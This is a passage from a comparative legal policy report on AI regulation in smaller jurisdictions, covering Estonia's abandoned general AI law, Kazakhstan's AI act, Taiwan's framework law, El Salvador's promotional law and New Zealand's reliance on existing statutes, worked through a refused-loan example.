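The study covered six areas: the public sector, the private sector, criminal liability, product safety and consumer protection, data protection, and competition and tax law. These areas have little in common. In competition law, the concern was that rival shops' pricing software might settle on the same high price without any agreement between the owners. In tax law, the question was whether the state should tax the work of robots, and in administrative law, whether an official decision needs a human signature. A single act covering all of these issues would be either very long or too vague to guide anyone,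 and a small ministry would need expertise in every field at once.

The variety of the issues is a reason against a complete code, but a short act could still cover the problems they share. Kerikmäe and colleagues themselves say that the team chose a horizontal approach over a sector-by-sector one, and their rule of attribution would apply in every sector. Other duties could be just as general, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, checking that a system still works lawfully, and answering to a supervisor.

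Estonia's justice ministry (Justiitsministeerium) looked for an existing statute that could hold duties like these but found none. The laws on administrative procedure, public information and the civil service apply only to public bodies. The data-protection act does not deal with equal treatment or protect information about companies, and the equal-treatment act seemed the wrong place for rules on how to run algorithms. The ministry therefore proposed a new act for the public and private sectors. It left out police analysis of large datasets, criminal procedure, defence and civil liability, because each needed separate study. The ministry accepted part of the variety argument, but not the conclusion that Estonia needed no general act.

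### Too early to regulate

The other reason Nyman-Metcalf reports is that in many cases the technology was not developed enough to be regulated meaningfully. The EU's experience partly supports this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could pass the Act. If an Estonian law had taken effect in 2022, as the Justice Ministry planned, it might have needed revision within a year.

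Calling AI "too immature" to regulate can mean that it does not yet do much, which is no longer true, or that it is changing too quickly for rules to keep up, which still is. But AI may keep changing that quickly for decades, so this cannot be a reason to wait until the technology settles. Meanwhile, companies and public bodies will build their work around systems that nobody had to test, and later rules will be harder to introduce.

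Legislators can reduce the problem by writing rules about effects, as Justiitsministeerium did in its outline. A private company's system would have counted as high-risk if its use had legal or similarly serious consequences for someone, threatened life or health, risked considerable loss, or produced results that people could not reasonably avoid. Because this test does not depend on how the software works, it would have covered a language model that decides on loans, although the ministry wrote it more than two years before ChatGPT was released. But a test this broad would leave small firms dependent on guidance, as Guernsey's data-protection law does.

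### The case for technology-neutral law

The four premises support a policy that Estonia had followed for two decades. According to Nyman-Metcalf, Estonia chose in the late 1990s and early 2000s to treat technology as a tool and to write digital methods into general legislation instead of passing laws on particular technologies. New Zealand's government has since applied similar reasoning to AI.

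Technology-neutral rules have several advantages. Because they do not define AI, nobody can escape them by arguing that a product falls outside the definition. They treat the same wrong the same way, so a customer refused a loan because of ethnic origin has the same complaint whether a clerk or a computer refused it. They also let courts reuse earlier decisions. For example, Estonia's Supreme Court held in 2015 that information an authority gives a person must not be misleading, and this should apply equally to the chatbots that Estonian agencies now run. Data-protection law is the clearest success. In Estonia, as on the Isle of Man, it already covers AI that processes personal data, and the 2019 team saw no need for a general amendment.

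Laws that do not mention technology may still assume that a human is acting. Estonia's AI Taskforce found that several rules on administrative procedure presumed immediate action by a person. The criminal law on committing an offence through someone else has the same limitation. The British ruling on AI inventors showed that a court may be unable to read such wording broadly.

Neutral rules can also have unequal results, because software repeats a mistake much faster than an official. Justiitsministeerium describes a faulty algorithm in Sweden that stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people and was later found to be wrong in 10 to 15 per cent of cases. In Spain, about 500,000 people missed a subsidy for electricity bills after an algorithm decided on their claims. Each of these people may have had a good case under ordinary administrative law. But people who don't know that an algorithm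 was involved, or can't find out how it reached its decision, have little chance of spotting and proving the error. Individual appeals also come after the money has stopped.

The most serious objection to relying on general law is that liability rules determine who is responsible after harm occurs, while many AI problems call for checks beforehand. General law can require such checks, as data-protection law does with impact assessments, but only where a legislature has already written the duty. A government that relies on general law therefore has to review its statutes to find where no such duty exists.

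The Estonian dispute also shows how close the two approaches can be. The Justice Ministry wanted a separate statute, but it would have covered all "algorithmic systems", including programs that follow fixed rules and do not learn. The ministry argued that these programs can harm people's rights too. Its proposal was more technology-neutral than the EU's AI Act, which excludes them.

### What Estonia's advisers proposed instead

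Estonia's AI Taskforce wanted legislators to remove outdated rules that prevent the use of AI, clarify who is liable and how people share that liability, and restrict AI only where there was reason to expect significant harm without state intervention.

Removing a rule that requires a human may remove only an outdated formality, or it may remove the last point at which someone checks a decision. The university team proposed a general clause allowing any authority to issue decisions automatically, without an official's direct involvement. The Estonian Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium) replied that such an unconditional power could breach the constitution, which requires the state to act on the basis of law and guarantees proper procedure. Tax, policing, immigration and social benefits raise different problems and need different safeguards. The ministry would have allowed an automated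 decision only where the official had no discretion and a specific statute permitted it. On this point the ministry, which advocated a separate act, was more careful than the university team about differences between sectors.

The taskforce's test for restrictions is reasonable, but it depends on knowing which systems are likely to cause serious harm. The taskforce opposed a central register of autonomous systems as unreasonable anticipatory regulation and preferred open standards and information exchange. The Justice Ministry considered registration important because without an overview the state cannot know which systems affect people's rights or need a legal basis. A register costs money and may soon be out of date. A government without one needs another source of information, such as complaints, audits or reports from sector regulators, or it will learn of serious harm only after it has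 happened.

One strong point in favour of the taskforce's position was that Justiitsministeerium had no data in 2020 showing that the systems in use in Estonia were violating rights on a large scale. The ministry said its plan was aimed at future risks and drew on foreign examples. It also warned that Estonian requirements that differed from those of other countries could fragment the EU market and make Estonia less competitive.

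### What became of the proposals

The Commission's plan for an EU regulation led Estonia's government to give up the idea of a general national law in 2021 and take an active part in the EU negotiations, as Nyman-Metcalf reports. On 12 February 2026, ministers approved Estonia's support for simplifying the EU's digital legislation, according to Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026), a letter from the Government Office to parliament.

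Estonia therefore never tested whether general law is enough without a separate AI law. Few powerful AI systems were in use until 2021, and the EU AI Act, a dedicated AI law, has been in force there since August 2024. That Act does not apply as domestic law in the Isle of Man or the Cayman Islands, so Estonia's lack of a national AI act is not evidence of how well general law alone would protect their residents.

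The record of the individual amendments is patchy. The clearest changes to Estonian law came before the taskforce's report. From 1 January 2019 the tax authority could issue certain decisions without an official's involvement, such as refunds of overpaid tax and demands for a missing return. A similar power for environmental charges took effect the same day. Pilving and Mikiver, writing in the Estonian courts' yearbook, also list unemployment insurance among the fields with such powers in 2019. By 2020 about half of the Unemployment Insurance Fund's benefit decisions were made entirely by computer, according to a statement by a member of its council reported by AlgorithmWatch.

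Pilving and Mikiver also mention a plan to put a bill before parliament by June 2020 that would amend existing laws, including the law on administrative procedure. The general clause that the university team wanted has not become the basis for automated decisions. Nyman-Metcalf writes that such decisions still depend on authorisations in the statutes for each field, and that Estonian law has no single definition of them. It is unclear whether parliament enacted the 2019 proposals on state liability, attribution to private users and criminal law.

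Estonia waited for the EU to act on compensation. The university team advised waiting for the Commission's work on product liability, and the Justice Ministry left civil liability out of its plan because it expected the EU to address it. The EU replaced its directive on defective products, but the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Courts therefore still have to decide many claims against users of AI systems under Estonia's general law of obligations.

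## What a dedicated AI law contains

El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Taiwan all passed dedicated AI laws in 2025. Kazakhstan puts duties on whoever owns an AI system, Taiwan assigns nearly every task to the government, and El Salvador shields companies from some liability if they register and follow the rules.

### The case for a separate statute

A dedicated law can define AI once for every sector. Without a common definition, the bank regulator, the health ministry and the courts may each define AI differently. A company that sells the same software to a bank and a hospital might then face AI rules for one sale but not the other. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, see avoiding this inconsistency as the practical value of the Kazakh definition, which separates AI systems from other digital products.

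A mistake in a dedicated law's definition of AI affects every sector. Legislators also define AI differently, so a foreign company that sells in Kazakhstan, El Salvador and Taiwan has to work with three definitions. Kazakhstan's and El Salvador's compare software with human intelligence, while Taiwan's covers systems that operate autonomously and use machine learning. A payroll program that only follows written rules is outside the Taiwanese definition, but a Salvadoran lawyer could argue that it meets El Salvador's because working out wages normally takes human intelligence.

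A dedicated law can also name the people who must act. Under negligence law, a judge decides after an injury who should have taken more care. If a statute names them beforehand, a company can budget for the work, insure against failure and divide the tasks by contract. But AI supply chains rarely fit a short list of roles. A hospital may buy a product that a local firm built on a foreign company's model, then adjust it using its own records. A statute with two or three roles can leave out one of these organisations, or give two of them the same task so that each assumes the other has done it.

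The best reason for a new statute is that it can make every owner of an AI system look for dangers before anyone is hurt, even if the system processes no personal data and the owner has no sector regulator. The main objection is cost. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that companies must classify their systems, keep technical records and sometimes undergo an audit, which particularly strains small firms. Many of these firms' systems, such as a restaurant's booking assistant, could do little damage. Limiting the duties to risky uses reduces the cost, but someone then has to decide which uses are risky.

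With one authority in charge, people know where to complain and the state can build up expertise in one place. But naming an authority does not give it staff. Governments also tend to choose a body whose main job is to promote AI, and officials who have been persuading a company to invest are badly placed to investigate it. El Salvador's agency has to both develop and supervise the sector, and Taiwan chose its National Science and Technology Council, which funds research.

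Governments also hope that an AI law will reassure investors and trading partners. Khamidullina and Greshnikov argue that clear rules often strongly influence decisions to enter a market, but they offer no evidence that investment in Kazakhstan has grown. The country's law is less than a year old. The benefit for trade is more doubtful, because the EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the adequacy status that helps Guernsey and the Isle of Man under data-protection law. A Kazakh company that sells recruitment software in Germany must meet the EU's requirements in full, however closely Kazakh law resembles them.

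### Kazakhstan's risk levels and autonomy scale

Kazakhstan's AI law has 31 articles. Some set principles for the state or provide for a national AI platform and data libraries. The rules for companies are mainly in Articles 15 to 21. The law defines AI broadly, but its duties apply to AI systems. A system's results include information, decisions and actions, so the law covers both software that only gives advice and software that sends a payment.

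The law sorts AI systems into three levels according to what could happen if the system were disrupted or stopped:

- Minimal risk: the effect on users would be minimal.
- Medium risk: users could work less efficiently and suffer financial loss or moral harm, such as distress.
- High risk: the result could be an emergency, or serious damage to defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives.

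This test works well for software that runs a power grid but badly for a loan-scoring system, where the main danger is that it keeps running and refuses the wrong people. If it stopped, the bank's staff could assess applications themselves for a few days, so the owner could reasonably choose one of the two lower levels. The EU's Act instead classifies systems by purpose, and lists scoring people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses.

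Owners or holders classify their own systems under official rules for information technology. They have a reason to choose a low risk level, since Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect high-risk systems to need much fuller technical files. The AI law does not require the ministry to approve the choice.

Kazakhstan's legal database records that a law of 24 June 2026 amended the paragraph on risk levels and four other provisions, including the definition of an AI system. The changes took effect sixty days after publication. All five provisions relied on terms from older information technology legislation, so the amendments were probably meant to match the vocabulary of the country's new Digital Code. That code, which also covers AI, took effect on 12 July, according to Moore Kazakhstan (2026).

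The separate autonomy scale runs from systems that only make recommendations, through systems that a person can overrule, to systems that nobody can overrule. No duty in the AI law depends on a system's grade, and the law leaves special rules for highly autonomous systems to other legislation. If parliament writes such rules, a company could avoid them by adding a working cancel button that lets a person overrule the system.

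### Banned functions and labels

Article 17 of Kazakhstan's law bans AI systems with any of seven functions. Three of the bans, including the one on social scoring, follow the EU's list. Two others prohibit classifying people by biometric data in order to discriminate against them, and detecting people's emotions without their consent. The last two cover systems that break personal-data law and systems that produce illegal content, and they add little because that conduct was already unlawful.

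Kazakhstan's ban on emotion recognition applies in all settings, while the EU's covers only workplaces and schools. But the Kazakh ban does not apply to people who consent, and employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. Article 17 also bans any system that has a listed function, whatever its main purpose. A general-purpose chatbot can guess a writer's mood from a message, so on a literal reading the ban could extend to most chatbots. Regulators will presumably consider what a system is for, but the article does not limit the ban by purpose.

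Under Article 21, anyone who distributes "synthetic results" must include a machine-readable mark and an easily noticeable warning. The definition covers only material that simulates a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or events that did not happen. Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January* describes the duty more broadly, as applying to any image, video, recording or text made with AI. Under the definition, an AI-written description of a washing machine does not need a label, but an AI-written short story probably does, since its events did not happen.

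The system's owner or holder must tell users about synthetic content. Article 21 also requires that users be told when AI has helped to produce goods or services, but this rule does not itself specify who must tell them.

The law also covers copyright. Developers may train a model on published works unless the author or rights holder has prohibited it in a machine-readable form, such as a signal in a website's code. A work made with AI has copyright protection only if a person contributed creatively to it. A sufficiently creative prompt can have copyright of its own.

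### What owners must do

Article 18 requires owners and holders to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and predictable risks, assess them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, address them, and update this work at least once a year. An owner who finds that a system may have a banned function must act immediately, shutting it down if necessary. Owners must also protect the system against failures and intruders, keep documentation, support users, and let them read the user agreement before they start. Article 15 applies these duties at every risk level, although the amount of documentation depends on the system's impact.

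Users may ask the owner to explain results that affect their rights, and may ask what data the system used. The user agreement partly sets the procedure for explanations and how much data users can access. The owner normally writes that agreement, and so can make these rights quite narrow. Users may also refuse to deal with an AI system unless another law requires them to.

Article 19 of the law requires an audit only when owners want their high-risk systems included on a list of "trusted" systems, which government agencies keep for their own sectors. The auditor checks the quality and legality of the training data and looks for banned functions. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that audits are compulsory for high-risk systems that form part of critical information infrastructure. That duty seems to come from information-security rules, because Article 17 requires such systems to meet the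 same security requirements as state systems. A private hospital whose diagnostic software is high-risk but not part of critical information infrastructure can avoid the audit by not applying to the list.

### The roles the law leaves out

Kazakhstan's law does not define developers, distributors or integrators (firms that build AI into another company's systems). Khamidullina and Greshnikov argue that this makes it hard to divide responsibility between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local firm that installs its model and the Kazakh company that owns the finished system. Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating or operating a system, including developers, responsible according to their role, but it does not list each role's tasks.

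Article 1 does not define owners and holders either, although they have most of the duties. This matters most when a company rents AI over the internet. A dental clinic in Almaty that subscribes to a foreign chatbot does not own it. If the clinic is only a user, only a company abroad has the duty to manage risks. If the clinic is a holder, it must assess a system it cannot inspect.

One of the main advantages of a dedicated law is that everyone knows in advance who must act. A law that is least clear about AI bought from abroad therefore has a serious weakness in a country where that is the most common arrangement. Companies can fill part of the gap by contract, as Khamidullina and Greshnikov recommend, but a small clinic cannot negotiate terms with a global supplier.

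### The companion law

On the day he signed the AI law, Kazakhstan's president also signed *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), which changes eleven older statutes. Some changes have little or nothing to do with AI, such as those on shop cash registers and cash deliveries to villages. Others contain some of the most useful protections in the package, so Kazakhstan's approach combines a dedicated law with amendments to existing ones.

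The amended consumer law requires sellers, manufacturers and contractors to warn customers about the risks of goods and services that contain AI, and to explain how to use them safely. The warning can be on the label or in the accompanying documents. This partly repairs Article 21 of the AI law by naming who must inform the customer. An amendment to the media law allows AI-made media products to be distributed only with the information that the AI law requires.

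The changes to data-protection law go further by prohibiting fully automated processing of personal data that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, unless the person consents or a statute allows it. An organisation that uses such processing must explain it, accept objections and answer them within three working days. The changes also ban the indiscriminate harvesting of personal data from public sources to build databases, and restrict biometric identification in public places.

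These rules also correct a mistake in the AI law. Article 7 gives the right to information about automated decisions to "the user" whom they affect, but the law defines a user as someone who uses the system to perform a task. When a person applies for a loan, the user of the bank's scoring system is the bank's employee. The amended data-protection law gives the right to the person whose data the system processes, which covers the applicant. But it defines automated processing as processing without the organisation's participation, so a bank could argue that the rule does not apply once an employee has clicked "approve".

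Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that penalties also come from another statute, the Code of Administrative Offences, and that its fines are modest for medium and large companies. The companion law does not amend that code. To understand a business's full legal position, both the business and the officials who enforce the AI law therefore have to read it alongside the consumer, data-protection, media and penalty legislation.

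### Taiwan's framework law

Taiwan, with about 23 million people, is one of the largest of the smaller jurisdictions, and its chip industry gives it unusual influence over AI hardware. Its AI Basic Act (*人工智慧基本法*; Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2026) took effect on 14 January 2026. The Act has only 20 articles, most of which begin with what the government should do. The government must fund AI, train workers, open up public data, help people who lose their jobs to AI and assess the risks of its own systems.

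The Act "does not impose any obligations on the private sector", according to Li and Hsiung (2026), in *AI Watch*. Article 5 comes closest, requiring clear warnings on high-risk products, but it applies only after a sector regulator has consulted the Ministry of Digital Affairs and classed the product as high-risk. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance, but does not itself give an injured person a claim.

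The Act mainly orders the government to update existing law. Article 18 gives ministries two years to review the laws and measures they administer, and to write, amend or repeal rules where the old ones conflict with the Act or leave something out. Until then, regulators must fill gaps by interpreting existing law in line with the Act. Focus Taiwan reports a deadline of January 2028 for the ministries' regulations and industry guidelines. A committee under the premier coordinates the work. It first met on 23 June 2026, according to IFLR's *From principles to practice* (2026).

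In July 2026 the digital ministry published *人工智慧風險分類框架* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026), a risk classification framework that regulators must follow. A regulator first lists how its industry uses AI, then checks each use against 20 types of risk, from security flaws and discrimination to AI agents that exceed their authority. Next it asks whether the use could cause serious harm, leaving aside any safeguards already in place. It then checks whether existing law deals with the risk and chooses measures to fill the gaps, ranging from industry codes to labels, prior approval and bans.

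The result for loan scoring is very different from Kazakhstan's. The framework's examples of serious harm include being refused credit with no way to appeal or get an explanation. A financial regulator who followed that example would class loan scoring as high-risk, however reliable the software was. But the classification depends on the regulator, who is also supposed to weigh the disadvantages of not adopting AI.

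*Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, published by Stanford FSI (2026), recommends this approach to Taiwan's neighbours. The approach has clear advantages for a small civil service, since parliament can agree on 20 short articles more easily than on a full code and each regulator works on the sector it knows. But residents gain no new enforceable protection until the regulators finish, and the Act contains no penalty for a ministry that misses the deadline. Protection may even fall in the meantime, because under Article 11 officials should favour new technologies and services when AI rules conflict with other rules, as long as they respect the Act's seven principles.

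### El Salvador's promotional law

El Salvador passed its *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), or law to promote AI and technologies, in February 2025 and amended it in July to give its new AI agency a budget and management structure. As the title suggests, the law is mostly promotional. It sets up the agency, encourages laboratories and training, and offers registered companies legal protections. One is that developers and operators who made reasonable efforts to meet safety and ethical standards are not liable when other people misuse their tools.

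Article 18 does bind companies. Anyone who uses AI commercially, or to decide on access to rights or services, must tell the person affected whether AI made or contributed to the decision. They must explain the process clearly and let the person challenge the decision before a competent human, who can change or cancel it. A company that fails to do this also loses the law's protections.

The agency added further duties in August 2025 with the *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, 2025), its implementing rules. These require operators, the report's deployers, to register systems that are the controlling factor in important decisions in six fields:

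- health care;
- credit and insurance;
- biometric identification in public places;
- government powers and services;
- employment, where no human meaningfully supervises the decision;
- education and professional licences.

Operators of these systems must also assess their impact, including tests for bias, and review their performance regularly. They can show compliance through certification or by joining a supervised trial. Systems already in use had to be registered within twelve months, by early September 2026. A company that only offers a general-purpose model does not have to register. The rules cover a foreign company if it targets El Salvador and makes decisions of the listed kinds about its residents. The law is clearer than Kazakhstan's about which company has the duty and when foreign businesses are covered, both of which matter to a small importer of AI.

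With these rules, El Salvador's law is a promotional statute with some binding duties rather than a typical framework law. But the rules also narrow the statute. The statute requires notice whenever AI contributed significantly to a decision, even if a person made it. The agency's rules require notice only if no human meaningfully reviewed the decision and it harmed the person's rights or finances in one of seven fields. They also make the agency's guidance on human review optional, although the statute gives people the right to challenge a decision before a human. In court, a person could argue that the statute prevails over the agency's rules.

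### What is new in the duties

Khamidullina and Greshnikov conclude that much of Kazakhstan's AI law formalises requirements that companies already faced. This is truer of some duties than others, and in other small jurisdictions it depends on the laws already in force.

The duty to label synthetic content is mostly new. Older laws on fraud, harassment or sexual images apply when someone deceives or harms another person, or makes a prohibited kind of image. Kazakhstan's Article 21 applies even if the fake hurts nobody, so an official can act on a missing label without proving damage or intent. Fraudsters will leave the label off, so the rule mainly affects legitimate companies and the platforms that carry their content. El Salvador's rules on handling AI-generated content are voluntary. Taiwan's Act lists disclosure or labelling among the principles for government, so companies have no duty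 to label until a regulator creates one.

The duty to explain automated decisions is much less new. On the Isle of Man, data-protection law already lets people ask for human review of a significant decision that software made alone. Kazakhstan's equivalent is an amendment to a data-protection statute, and it does not explicitly require a human to consider the objection. Copying it would add little to Manx law apart from the three-day deadline. El Salvador's Article 18 would add more, because it also covers decisions in which a person relied heavily on AI. If a Manx bank employee always followed the software's advice, the resulting decisions could fall outside the present rule, but Article 18 would clearly cover them.

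Some companies already have to manage risks before harm occurs. Banks and other licensed firms often have similar duties under their sector's rules, and organisations that process personal data must assess high-risk uses. Kazakhstan's Article 18 extends the duty to systems that neither set of rules covers, such as software that calculates the load on a footbridge. El Salvador's law would impose no compulsory requirements on that software, because its Article 17 limits them to systems that handle confidential, restricted or personal data. But Kazakhstan's Article 18 does not require owners to send their risk assessments to anyone, so a missing assessment might go unnoticed until the ministry asked for it or the footbridge failed.

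## Which harms each approach leaves uncovered

To find out whether the law in force really covers a harm, a government can ask four questions about it:

- Does anyone have a legal duty to prevent the harm or put it right?
- Who has that duty, and can local authorities reach them?
- What can the injured person obtain, such as an explanation, a new decision or the removal of an image?
- Who will enforce the duty if the responsible person ignores it?

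People can go unprotected because the law has a gap, because it is unclear, or because it is not enforced, and each problem needs a different fix. Suppose a landlord uses AI to screen tenants. In many places landlords have no duty to tell applicants that software rejected them, and only a legislature, or a body to which it has delegated the power, can fill that gap. The law may also be unclear on whether a score that the landlord bought from a credit agency counts as the landlord's own decision. A regulator's guidance or a court ruling could settle that without a new statute. Rejecting tenants for their ethnic origin is illegal in most countries, but applicants who never learn why they were rejected rarely complain. Another statute would not help them much if no official has the time or the power to check.

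### New Zealand's reliance on existing law

New Zealand, with a little over five million people, has explained more fully than most smaller jurisdictions why it decided not to pass an AI act. On 26 June 2024 a cabinet committee agreed to use existing mechanisms "in preference to developing a standalone AI Act". *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a cabinet paper from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, gives the reasons. Ministers considered the country's privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws largely technology-neutral and easy to update. They also thought that AI has too many uses for a single set of rules, and that regulating "speculated harms" could reduce productivity. They would intervene only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, preferring quicker tools such as voluntary guidance, industry codes and technical standards.

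The ministers were right that these statutes are technology-neutral, but a neutral statute treats a computer only as strictly as a person. If a human lender does not have to give reasons for refusing a loan, neither does a lender that uses AI.

The government kept to this position in its first AI strategy, published in July 2025. MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the cabinet paper behind the strategy, commits New Zealand to rules no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries. This limits how strict regulation can be without setting a minimum level of protection. According to MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, part of the strategy, the country can follow the OECD's AI principles without adding to existing law.

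Four statutes do most of the work:

- The Privacy Act 2020 governs how organisations collect, use and keep personal information.
- The Fair Trading Act 1986 bans misleading conduct in trade, so a shop is responsible if its chatbot invents a refund policy.
- The Human Rights Act 1993 bans discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and services. This includes practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without good reason.
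- The Companies Act 1993 requires directors to act with reasonable care, which can include care over the AI that their company uses. They owe this duty to the company, so a customer whom the AI harms usually cannot rely on it.

In November 2026 the Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, published guidance on how the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act 1986 apply to AI. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) reports that its deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said businesses remain accountable whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions. The commission also wants boards to monitor where their companies use AI and how it influences decisions. Guidance like this works well for clarifying existing rules, but it cannot create a duty that neither act contains.

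### What the Privacy Act requires of an automated decision

The Privacy Act applies to automated decisions because they use personal information. An organisation must collect only the information it needs and tell people why it is collecting it. Since May 2026 it must generally also tell them when it gets their information from someone else, such as a credit agency. Before using the information, it must take reasonable steps to check that the information is accurate and up to date. People can ask to see and correct the information an organisation holds about them, including scores generated by software. Foreign companies that do business in New Zealand have the same duties.

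The Act does not require an organisation to say that software made a decision, or to explain how. Unlike European data-protection law, it gives people no right to have a human reconsider the result. Private companies do not have to assess a risky system before using it, although the Privacy Commissioner recommends this. The right of access is limited because a company can sometimes withhold information that would reveal a trade secret, so an applicant could learn their score but not why it was low.

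Rules on biometrics, the automated use of features such as faces and voices to recognise or analyse people, are much stronger. The Privacy Commissioner can issue binding codes under the Privacy Act without a vote in Parliament. A code on biometric processing took effect in November 2025, and organisations that already used the technology had until August 2026 to comply. A supermarket that wants to use facial recognition must first establish that it works and that the benefit is in proportion to the intrusion. It must also adopt safeguards and tell shoppers. The code also places restrictions on using biometrics to guess people's emotions or sort them by characteristics such as ethnicity.

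With this code, New Zealand filled a real gap in its law on one kind of AI without passing an AI act. The code creates a duty, places it on the organisation using the system, lets people complain, and lets the commissioner investigate, so all four questions have an answer. But it applies only to biometric information, so it doesn't cover a lender that judges people by their spending habits or a chatbot that guesses a customer's mood from typed messages.

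### The critics and the government's answer

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, agrees with ministers that New Zealand does not yet need an AI-specific law, but disagrees with them about how well existing law works. In 2024 he told the cabinet that organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance, and that officials should quickly resolve how existing rules apply, which would show whether the rules needed strengthening. By June 2025 he was more critical, writing that there were "known regulatory gaps" and that he had not yet seen any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they did not. He suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step.

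The ministry consulted universities, research institutes and industry on a draft of the strategy. They broadly agreed that the country needed one, but many called for more direct government intervention.

Both sides use business uncertainty as evidence. The 2024 cabinet paper cited a survey in which only 28 per cent of businesses said they understood the legal and ethical implications of AI well, and another in which 78 per cent of small firms worried that AI was outpacing regulation. Ministers concluded that they should reassure companies by ruling out heavy new rules, while Webster concluded that companies needed to know what the current rules require. His reading fits the surveys better, since a firm that does not understand its existing duties gains little from a promise not to add heavy new ones. The ministry partly accepted the point by publishing voluntary guidance for businesses alongside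 the strategy.

In its formal answer in 2024, a minute released by MBIE, the committee noted Webster's concerns and added that agencies "may consider" how existing rules apply to AI. In 2025 ministers said they could update the law "based on evidence", but no agency had to collect that evidence. A government that waits for others to show it gaps in its laws will learn of them mainly from people who have already been harmed.

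Some smaller jurisdictions have looked for gaps more systematically. Estonia's 2019 study went through its statutes field by field, although for much weaker AI systems than today's. Taiwan's risk classification framework comes closest to a proper count of gaps, but the ministries have until January 2028 to finish their reviews. Switzerland's survey of its federal agencies recorded what they were doing about AI, but not which harms they had missed. Webster cited an international survey in which four out of five New Zealanders did not consider current regulation of AI adequate. That measures public confidence, and people may think the law covers more or less than it does. Most of the remaining evidence is the opinion of officials, lawyers and academics who know the statutes well but have not tested them against a list of harms.

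During the 2026 election campaign, the New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) criticised the "light-touch" approach and promised an Office of AI, a responsible senior minister and clear standards to keep decisions about people's lives accountable to people. It did not promise an AI act. As of 27 November, the election result still depended on special votes, which officials count after election day, according to PILLAR NZ's *Australia's Digital Crackdown Is a Warning for New Zealand* (2026). PILLAR, a lobby group that opposes much online regulation, has nevertheless drafted a bill that would give people a right to meaningful explanations and human review when government agencies use AI.

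### A loan refused without a reason

Suppose a resident applies online for a car loan and an AI system refuses it within seconds. The lender gives no reason, so the applicant cannot tell whether the software confused them with someone who did not pay their debts, marked down everyone from a neighbourhood where most people belong to one ethnic group, or refused the loan because their income was too low.

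New Zealand law deals best with the mistaken identity. The applicant can ask for their information and have it corrected, and can complain to the Privacy Commissioner if the lender did not take reasonable steps to check it. The Human Rights Act clearly covers the unfair treatment of the neighbourhood, but it is hard to enforce here because a complaint needs evidence of a pattern, and the lender has the figures that would show one. If the refusal was based on income, there is a gap in the law, because the applicant has no general right to be told so. People refused by a government agency can ask for a written statement of the reasons under the Official Information Act 1982.

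Since March 2025, New Zealand banks have had to run programmes for treating consumers fairly, which under the statute includes acting transparently. It is unclear whether a bank meets this standard if it refuses people by computer and never explains why. The Financial Markets Authority, which supervises these programmes, could settle the question in guidance. Its answer might close much of the gap for bank customers without an amendment, but it would not help people who apply to a landlord or an employer.

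The applicant does better on the Isle of Man, again under a law that is not about AI. The GDPR rules that apply there entitle the applicant to a human review of a fully automated decision and to meaningful information about its logic. An employee's token approval could take a decision outside these rules. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the agency can have duties of its own. Manx courts do not have to follow this ruling, but they would probably give it weight because the wording of their law is nearly the same.

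In Kazakhstan, an applicant refused by a bank would have to rely on the amended data-protection law, because the AI law gives its right to information to the system's user. Under that law, the bank must explain the process and answer an objection, but it may avoid both duties if an employee approves each refusal.

Colorado's act of 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals directly with this kind of decision. A business within its scope must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, it must explain the system's role, and the person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the result. The state's attorney general enforces the act, and applicants cannot sue under it. But refused borrowers in Colorado already had a right to specific reasons under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity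 Act, which dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. For loans, the new act mainly adds notice of the software and the chance of human review. It adds more in fields such as housing and employment, where American law gives people fewer rights to an explanation.

| Question | New Zealand | Isle of Man | Kazakhstan | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to explain the refusal? | No general duty on private lenders | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | Yes, under the 2026 act and federal credit law |
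| Who has the duty? | Nobody | The lender, and possibly the credit agency | The lender | The lender |
| What can the applicant obtain? | Their own data and corrections | Information on the logic, and human review | An explanation and an answer to an objection | Reasons, corrections and human review |
| Who enforces these rights? | Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal | Information Commissioner and the courts | The ministry in charge of AI | Attorney general for the act; federal agencies and courts for credit law |

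The best and worst results in this example both come from places that rely largely on older laws. The difference is whether the legislature has ever given people a right to know why an organisation refused them. New Zealand could add such a right to the Privacy Act in a few clauses, and if it applied to human decisions too, companies could not avoid it by having an employee formally approve the software's decision. Even a good explanation covers only one applicant, so a person who learns that their postcode lowered their score still does not know whether the software did the same to thousands of others. Only a regulator that can demand figures for all the lender's decisions is likely to find that out.

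### A sexual deepfake

A general AI law does much worse when a person deliberately uses AI to harm someone else. Suppose someone uses a free app to turn an ordinary photograph of a former partner into a realistic sexual image, then sends it to the partner's colleagues. The victim wants the image removed and the sender stopped.

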